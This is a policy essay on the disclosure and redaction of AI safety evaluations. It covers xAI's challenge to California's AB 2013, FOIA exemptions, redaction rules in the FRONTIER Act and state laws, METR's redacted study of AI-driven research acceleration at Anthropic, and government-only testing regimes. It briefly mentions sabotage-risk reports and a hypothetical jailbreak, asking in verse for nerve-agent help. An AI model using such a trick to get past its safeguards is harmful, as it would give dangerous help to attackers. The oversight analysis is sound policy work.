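AB 2013 has become the main test of these arguments for AI. It requires a high-level summary covering at least 12 topics and has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague. In its motion for an injunction, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

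Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The day after suing, xAI had posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries without going to court.

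The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that wasn't enough for an injunction. He still lacked evidence about whether California was asking for more than it needed.

xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeals judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on November 18. They cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to their decision, but these suggest that California is likely to win this round.

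Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Sokhansanj points out that the same reasoning could apply to financial, environmental and health disclosures. If xAI won on its takings claim instead, the threat to the three AI safety laws would be smaller, because they let developers redact trade secrets. California wants the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because, even if the state won under intermediate scrutiny, companies would have more room to challenge later disclosure laws.

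### Asking the government for the report

Information that a developer sends to a federal agency can reach the public, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". Halden can therefore invoke the exemption for information that doesn't meet the definition of a trade secret.

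Until 2019, courts generally asked whether releasing commercial information given to the government would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, in which a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary.

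Halden's 20% score might be exempt even if it gave competitors no advantage, provided Halden had kept it private and sent it to an agency in confidence. The exemption would not protect the score if Halden had already published it.

Journalists who are refused a test result may be able to rely on a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act. Under most exemptions, including the one for trade secrets, an agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Judges disagree about how far the amendment restores the old test of competitive harm.

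Exemption 4 also requires that the information come from someone outside the government. If the federal testing centre CAISI tests Halden's model itself, a journalist could argue that the score is the government's own work. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the Federal Reserve's use of Exemption 4 for records of its emergency loans, because the central bank had generated the information itself. Halden could reply that the score reveals something about the confidential model it supplied. Congress can avoid such disputes by writing a separate exemption into an AI law.

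Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold records but doesn't by itself require them to. A separate federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so officials have a strong reason to withhold records when in doubt.

### The economic argument for secrecy

Whatever the Constitution allows, legislators may still decide that some secrecy is good policy. The argument for it has three premises:

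1. Developers invest in better methods because they expect an advantage over rivals.
2. Rivals would use published information to copy those methods.
3. Foreign competitors would benefit without having to publish anything in return.

If all three hold, a duty to publish would reduce research and weaken the country that imposed it.

#### Investment

Suppose a new testing method costs Halden $60 million to develop and earns it an extra $40 million a year until rivals catch up. If that takes three years, Halden earns $120 million and the investment pays off. If Halden had to publish the whole method and rivals caught up in one year, it would earn only $40 million, so it wouldn't develop the method. But if it published only the scores, and rivals caught up a month sooner as a result, it would still earn about $117 million. The premise therefore supports keeping methods secret much more than keeping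 results secret.

Critics can add that developers also test because laws, customers and insurers require it, so they would still do some testing even if it gave them no advantage over rivals. Secrecy also leads companies to duplicate work. If five developers each spend $2 million writing similar biology questions, together they spend $10 million on questions they could have shared for $2 million. Some duplication is useful, though, because a flaw in a shared test would mislead all five.

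#### Copying by rivals

Competitors have other ways to learn a company's methods, such as hiring its staff. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time, reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). One lawsuit about employees and code can't show how much rivals learn from test reports, but hiring people who know the exact method is an obvious alternative to reading a summary of the results.

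A result can still help a rival by showing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that scored much better in mathematics by reasoning at length before answering, and kept most of the technique secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several of the same tests. OpenAI's scores may have encouraged DeepSeek, although DeepSeek could already have been working on the idea. The episode gives developers some reason to keep scores secret when they reveal a new approach, but it also suggests that hiding the method may delay rivals by only a few months. Most risk scores reveal no new approach, since every developer knows that a model trained on biology may learn something dangerous.

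#### Foreign competitors

The concern about foreign rivals is most convincing for data on research speed and for unfixed security flaws. A competitor in another country could use both without having to disclose anything itself. A disclosure law can partly address this by covering every company that offers models in its territory, as AB 2013 does in California, but it can't apply to a company that stays out of that market.

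Some foreign developers already publish much more than a risk report would contain. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone could run and test the model. A foreign intelligence service would learn far more by stealing Halden's weights than by reading its scores, so better security might protect American developers more than keeping reports secret would. For the few facts that would really help a foreign rival, a legislature can require a confidential report to officials, as the European Union does.

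All three premises concern losses to the developer, which can be much larger than the loss to society. Suppose Halden publishes a safeguard that blocks most requests for help with weapons, and Osier copies it. Halden loses a selling point worth perhaps $50 million, but Osier's model becomes safer, which benefits the public. Society loses only if companies stop developing such safeguards because they can't keep them to themselves.

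## Who decides what is redacted

Before a report comes out, someone has to decide which passages to withhold from the public. The developer, the reviewer, a government agency or a court could do this, and each would tend to make different mistakes.

| Decider | What it knows | Likely mistake | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What is secret and what it cost to produce | Removing bad news along with the secrets | Days |
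| Reviewer | Which evidence its conclusions depend on | Giving way to a developer whose cooperation it needs | Days |
| Agency | The full text, if the law requires the developer to hand it over | Keeping too much secret, because officials can be punished for leaks but rarely for caution | Weeks or months |
| Court | Whatever the two sides put before it | Accepting technical claims that it can't check | Months or years |

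Suppose Marlow has become an IVO and is assessing Halden. One paragraph of Marlow's report has five sentences. The first explains Halden's secret method for filtering dangerous questions, and the other four describe how Halden's managers switched the filter off for three weeks because it slowed the chatbot down.

Halden would like to remove the whole paragraph. Marlow would keep the last four sentences because its conclusion depends on them. Marlow may also know that Osier uses the same filter, which would weaken Halden's claim to a trade secret, but its confidentiality agreement with Osier prevents it from telling anyone. An official or a judge could cut only the first sentence, but would probably have to rely on Halden's claim that rivals don't know the method.

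### The FRONTIER Act's two standards

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the developer make the redactions in every case. It sets a looser standard for documents under section 4 than for IVO reports under section 5.

| | Section 4(f) | Section 5(m) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, compliance audit reports | IVO assessment reports |
| Standard | The redaction must serve a listed purpose | The redaction may go only as far as "reasonably necessary" for a listed purpose |
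| Purposes | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The first five, and personal privacy |
| Explanation to readers | Character of the redaction and a justification | The same |
| Who sees the full text | Under Secretary | Under Secretary; Attorney General on request |
| Official review of redactions | No procedure | Within 30 days, if an official asks |

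If Marlow's paragraph appeared in a compliance audit report, Halden could argue that it removed all five sentences "to protect a trade secret", as section 4(f) allows. In an IVO report, Halden would have to show that removing the last four was reasonably necessary, and it probably couldn't.

#### Trade secrets without a definition

Section 2 of the bill defines 22 terms but not "trade secret". A court would probably borrow the definition in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but it could choose the narrower one that federal judges in Washington have used for public records requests since 1983, which covers only plans, formulas, processes and devices used to make a product. Halden's private test questions would probably meet the first definition but might not meet the second. The Under Secretary could reduce this uncertainty by issuing regulations under section 3(e) on how developers must justify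 redactions.

The bill's other wording limits redaction a little. Its access rules protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but its redaction rules mention only trade secrets. Courts usually treat such a difference as deliberate, so Halden couldn't remove a figure just because it was confidential.

The bill doesn't define "risk-prevention mechanisms" either, and this is a bigger problem because the term could cover almost every safeguard a developer uses. Under section 4(f), Halden could remove the description of each one and leave readers with little more than the auditor's verdict.

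#### The redacted copy for officials

Two clauses on the compliance audit seem to conflict. Section 4(c)(5) lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see a redacted version of the report on request. This gives them nothing new, because the developer must already have published that version and sent it to both. But section 4(f)(2)(C) requires a developer that redacts any publication under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

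Halden could argue that the specific rule for audit reports overrides the general rule. The better reading is that both apply, so the Under Secretary gets the full report, but the Attorney General, who would have to take Halden to court, has a right only to the redacted version. This limit on the Attorney General's access looks like a drafting error. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had similar clauses that let the state's attorney general see the unredacted audit report on request.

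#### Redactions that go too far

Under section 5(j), the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review of a redaction in an IVO report. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was allowed. Section 5(j) specifies no consequence if it wasn't, but developers must publish a copy with only permitted redactions, and under section 5(p) a developer that doesn't can face a court order and a fine of up to $1 million a day.

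Suppose Halden publishes its report on December 31, 2031, without Marlow's paragraph, and an official asks for a review on January 10. The Under Secretary must decide by February 9. If Halden then refuses to restore the four sentences, the Attorney General has to sue. If a court rules against Halden after 200 days, the fine could reach $200 million, about 3% of its 2031 revenue. A fine that large is a strong threat, but Marlow's next report would be due by June 1, so the public might not read about the filter until a newer report had replaced this one.

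Neither Marlow nor a journalist could start the review, though Marlow could refer a suspected violation to the Attorney General. The bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive IVO reports, but one clause has the developer send them redacted copies, and it is unclear whether they would see anything more. They might have to decide whether a redaction was too broad without knowing what was under it.

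The agency could check redactions without waiting for a request. Under the 2016 chemical safety law, the Environmental Protection Agency must review at least a quarter of most companies' confidentiality claims, and many claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. With five very large developers each receiving two IVO reports a year, the Under Secretary would have only ten to check.

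#### Public records requests

Under Section 5(r), IVO reports, summaries and supporting materials sent to the Under Secretary are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers whole documents, whether or not they contain trade secrets. Even if the Under Secretary ruled that Halden had wrongly removed the four sentences, a journalist couldn't use the act to get those sentences from the agency.

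The exemption doesn't cover documents under section 4. To withhold an unredacted compliance audit or an incident report, the agency would have to rely on the ordinary exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Section 5(r) also doesn't mention state public records laws, which could apply to a copy that a state attorney general holds.

Section 5(r) also has a technical problem. Since 2009, the Freedom of Information Act has required new exemptions of this kind to cite paragraph 552(b)(3), and section 5(r) cites only section 552. A court would probably honour the exemption anyway, but Congress could avoid a dispute by adding the citation.

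### Redactions under the state laws

California's SB 53 lets developers redact what is "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. This is stricter than section 4(f) of the federal bill, which doesn't use the word "necessary". But SB 53 doesn't make developers send California the unredacted text. They only have to keep it for five years and describe each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows. An official who suspected Halden of hiding bad news would have to investigate before seeing the missing passage. New York's rewritten RAISE Act follows California closely.

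Illinois gives the auditor a part in the decision, perhaps by accident, because the auditor also checks whether the developer obeyed the limits on redactions. If Halden removed the four sentences about its managers, next year's auditor could report that as a violation. But Halden would also make its own redactions to that report before publishing it.

### What evaluators' contracts allow

No law yet requires an outside audit of a frontier developer, so what reviewers may publish depends on their contracts. The most important distinction in these contracts is whether the developer has a right to redact the report or a right to approve it. If the reviewer, Marlow, writes that "Halden's safeguards are inadequate because the filter fails in long conversations", a right of redaction would let Halden, the developer, remove the reason, but readers would see the gap. With a right of approval, Halden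 could refuse permission until Marlow changed "inadequate" to "open to improvement", and readers would not know that the wording had changed.

Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported editorial independence in September 2026 but sought strict control in private talks. One source said that the information that companies most want to protect can be what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk.

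Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by October 8. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models operate. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

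New reviewers are more likely to misunderstand a test or reveal a secret by mistake, so Anthropic has some reason to check their first reports. But a right to correct errors and remove secrets would be enough to deal with these mistakes.

METR's agreements have improved over time, though unevenly. Some earlier ones required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. In its study of four developers' internal agents in early 2026, METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish, but each company could redact its own non-public information. A company could also withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of that information. A developer with an alarming result could therefore have left the study without readers knowing it had taken part.

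Reviewers can also judge whether redactions are justified. In October 2025 METR examined a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. In March, METR (2026) again received an unredacted version of a sabotage report and described what the public version left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence, so its readers had only Anthropic's word that the omissions were reasonable.

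### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important dispute over redactions so far is about how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems greatly speed up their developers' work, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

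The evidence included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, figures on headcount and AI spending, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into a single score. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025.

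| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster have the scores of Anthropic's models risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| What if METR had analysed the data differently? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if the data include models from all developers? | 1.4 times |
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models overall? | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
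| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. If the true pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thought causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

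The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from staff who used the best internal model. They said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR warned that such answers are hard to interpret, but the staff figure doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half to waiting for experiments, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

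METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data arrived. METR's team members also disagreed with each other, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though most concluded that the pace had roughly doubled.

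#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

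METR acknowledged that outsiders therefore can't judge the evidence themselves and have to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Whether sceptics think the true figure is 1.3 or 3, they can't check which of the hidden records persuaded METR otherwise.

According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details of what drives the speedup were withheld because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. McCandlish accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

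#### The missing doubt

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

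The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't plainly false. But a rival would gain almost nothing from learning that Anthropic was unsure whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1, while a reader worried about the pace of research would want to know. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

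#### Parliament asks for the full report

On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She repeated the two reasons for the redactions and wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions make the work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

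Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that this didn't prevent the company from showing it to a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

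Anthropic's safety argument against this request is weak, because a parliamentary committee isn't going to train a frontier model. The company's fear of leaks is more reasonable. In 2018 another Commons committee compelled an American businessman visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, then published about 250 pages of them. Parliamentary privilege would protect a committee from a lawsuit if it published METR's report.

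Anthropic could instead let a few members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies. The committee has the power to demand documents, but it can't easily use it against a company whose records and senior managers are in the United States. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would avoid that problem.

### Whether publication would speed up rivals

Companies often claim that publication would hurt their business. Anthropic's second reason for secrecy is less common and concerns safety. The company argues that if rivals learned what made it faster, they would go faster too, and everyone would have less time to prepare for dangerous models.

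The argument works only for information that rivals don't already have and could use. It applies very unevenly to the kinds of evidence that METR examined, whether or not Anthropic removed them:

| Evidence | What a rival could do with it | Safety case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements in training methods | Copy the ones that worked best | Strong if the report explains the methods; weak for an overall figure |
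| Training compute used in each area | Divide its own budget in the same way | Fairly strong |
| Analysis of bottlenecks | Avoid delays that Anthropic has already solved | Strong for solutions; weaker for a list of problems |
| Scores of unreleased models | Judge how far behind it is and hurry | Moderate until the models come out |
| Surveys of how much AI helps staff | Very little, because it can ask its own staff | Weak |

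One objection is that rivals can already learn what they most need to know from the published conclusions. METR reported that AI assistance probably caused most of the speedup and that extra training compute did not. A rival that had been unsure whether to give its researchers more AI agents now has a good reason to do so. Anthropic can reply that a rival that knows what to try would still need months to work out how to do it, and that the redacted details could save it those months.

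Anthropic also profits from the secrecy it defends on safety grounds. An outsider can't tell which reason led it to remove a passage, since both would lead it to remove most of the same ones. Only passages that one reason would justify removing and the other wouldn't can show which matters more to the company. If safety is the real concern, Anthropic should leave in a survey result that embarrasses it but teaches rivals nothing, as well as a method that every rival already uses.

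Publication might also slow the industry down, because governments are more likely to restrict AI research if they see convincing evidence that it is accelerating. Suppose publishing METR's full report would help rivals reach a dangerous level of capability one month sooner. If it also raised the chance of an agreed one-year pause by 10 percentage points, the expected delay would be 1.2 months, slightly more than the month lost. If it raised the chance by only 2 points, publication would do more harm than good by this measure. The argument depends mostly on how governments would react, and Anthropic has no special knowledge of that.

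A time limit would suit both sides better than permanent secrecy. If Anthropic's research moves twice as fast as it used to, its methods from October 2026 should lose much of their value within a year or two. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep redacted passages for at least five years, but wouldn't require them to publish the passages once the reason for secrecy had gone.

### The METR report under the FRONTIER Act

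The July bill's redaction rules wouldn't apply to METR's study, because it was voluntary research that Anthropic could have refused to take part in, not a compliance audit or an IVO assessment. The bill wouldn't require an IVO to do such a study, because fast research isn't on its list of catastrophic risks. An IVO might still choose to do one, since safeguards that are adequate for today's models could become inadequate much sooner if the pace of progress doubles. Trahan's planned revision might require such a study, because it includes audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

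Suppose METR were a licensed IVO and had put its findings in an assessment report on Anthropic, which would almost certainly count as a very large developer. Anthropic couldn't have refused information that METR reasonably needed, though it could have set narrow security rules. METR would have sent all 100 pages to Anthropic and the Under Secretary at the same time, so a federal official could have checked METR's estimate against the full evidence.

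Anthropic would also have had to justify its redactions and limit them to what was reasonably necessary. The Under Secretary would probably have let it redact its training methods, because they are likely trade secrets and the bill also allows redactions for public safety. Anthropic could use the public safety provision for its argument about a roadmap. A good official might have restored some survey results and overall figures. Readers would have seen more than they did in November, but not enough to repeat METR's analysis.

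The bill gives foreign legislators no rights, so it would not help the British committee get the full report. Congress wouldn't automatically receive it either, and a journalist who requested it from the Commerce Department would face the restrictions in section 5(r).

The bill might also allow the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report. Its redaction rules cover passages that a developer removes from a publication, but don't clearly apply when a company writes a separate, more confident text for the public. The rule against knowingly giving a false impression covers only transparency reports, and Anthropic could defend its sentence as an honest summary of its central estimate.

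METR's contract protected readers better than the bill would in one respect, because it let METR tell them that its conclusions depended on evidence they weren't allowed to see. The bill requires a description and justification of each redaction, but it does not expressly allow the IVO to tell the public how much the missing passages mattered. Congress could add that permission in one sentence without exposing any secrets.

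## Reviews whose results only the government sees

A government can avoid most arguments over what to redact by testing AI models itself and publishing nothing. Officials then see all the evidence, and developers have less reason to fear that a competitor will read it. Everyone else has to trust that the government tests competently and acts on what it finds. In the United States, one bill would make such testing compulsory, and a voluntary scheme already works this way.

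### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for developers in 2023, introduced a bill on September 29, 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include:

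- the model's code and weights;
- its training data;
- the software that runs it;
- details of its training and architecture.

The bill requires more disclosure than Anthropic's agreement with METR, which keeps the architecture secret. It sets no security rules for the disclosed material, although the department has guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades.

Nobody could release a model, even as a free download, without meeting these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. But a developer would only have to take part in the programme, not pass its tests. If the department sent Halden a formal report finding that its new model gives useful help with nerve agents, nothing in the bill would stop Halden from releasing the model the next day. The bill also doesn't specify how long testing may take or whether Halden must wait for the results.

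The programme would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a much broader category than the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risk. It includes threats to critical infrastructure, deception by an AI system, significant erosion of civil liberties or healthy labour markets, and any "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines that last term so loosely that it would cover a shop's chatbot offering a refund against the shop's instructions.

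Outside reviewers would have a small role. The programme must arrange independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible", and these would be classified, so only people with security clearances could do them. The bill doesn't specify who would choose or pay the assessors. It calls for blind evaluations, which could reduce favouritism if testers didn't know whose model they were testing.

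The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would have to summarise the test results and recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

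Hawley said the bill would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, and Blumenthal said it would give the public the information it needs, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish test results. The public might learn something from the plan, but the bill doesn't specify whether Congress would receive a version it could publish.

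The bill also provides no new money. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers but would still amount to regulation, because companies would face fines for withholding information. Daniel Ho of Stanford told lawmakers that testing before release is not enough and that they should add a system for reporting incidents. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse when the current Congress ends.

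### What the federal government does now

#### The testing centre stops publishing

CAISI, the federal testing centre, used to publish some of its evaluations. In June 2026, White House officials, reportedly including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The centre was to continue testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

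The centre still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

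#### A framework that only participants have read

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, creates a classified set of tests for how well models can hack. The director of the NSA uses these tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order also creates the voluntary framework for early government access, which lets developers help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model next. The order doesn't require the framework to be secret.

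Officials finished the framework by August 1 and presented it to a group of companies three days later. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its reported contents. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either criterion. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release, and the government will hold them in high-security environments. The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download.

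On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the tests, and that the framework appears to be unclassified, since officials have shown it to private companies. A White House spokesperson replied that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

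More than two dozen organisations then asked the White House in a letter to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and entrench the largest developers, and that Congress should be involved.

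The government refused on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its list of the records, which ran to 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber threat information; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
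| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the same information-sharing law; confidential commercial information |

In its letter, the government claimed that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it couldn't release any part of them separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

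#### Auditors who report to the board

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though it allows for governments to write its terms into law later.

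Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended. If Halden intended its filter to stop half of all requests for help with weapons, and the filter did so, Halden could get a good report.

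Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board, so the government could learn as little from an audit as the public does. The administration hasn't explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

### The case for secrecy

#### Findings that attackers could use

A detailed test result can show people how to misuse a chatbot. If federal testers found that Halden's chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent whenever someone asks in verse, publishing the trick would help criminals until Halden fixed it. Even scores alone could help them. If published scores showed that one chatbot gives useful answers to 60% of dangerous requests and four others each do so for 2%, a terrorist would know which one to use.

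A university could use the same figures to decide which chatbot to avoid, and they would push the fifth company to improve its chatbot. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter, which makes the old score much less useful to an attacker. It can't add one to weights that people have already downloaded, so the case for secrecy is stronger for those models, but the government's framework appears to leave them out.

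#### What foreign governments could learn

The NSA has good reasons to classify the questions in its hacking tests. They may include software flaws that nobody has fixed, and the choice of tests could show a foreign government which attacks the agency worries about. Officials might also want to hide the threshold for a covered model, so that developers can't train a model to score just below it. But the order lets officials share assessments with developers, so those developers could learn more about the threshold than the public does. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the European Union, by contrast, publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems by risk.

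The government's own partner has shown that test results can be published while the questions stay private. In October, Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale is keeping the data private because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. It still reported that about 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy and that the best reached about 67%.

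#### Developers' candour

A developer may show officials more if it knows they won't publish the results. This matters most in a voluntary scheme, because developers can leave. If publication made two of five developers withdraw, the government would see results from only three, and the two missing models might be the most dangerous.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt that developers would withdraw. In late 2024 CAISI, then under an earlier name, and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies kept working with CAISI. Neither report was very damaging, though, so this doesn't show how a company would react to a damaging one.

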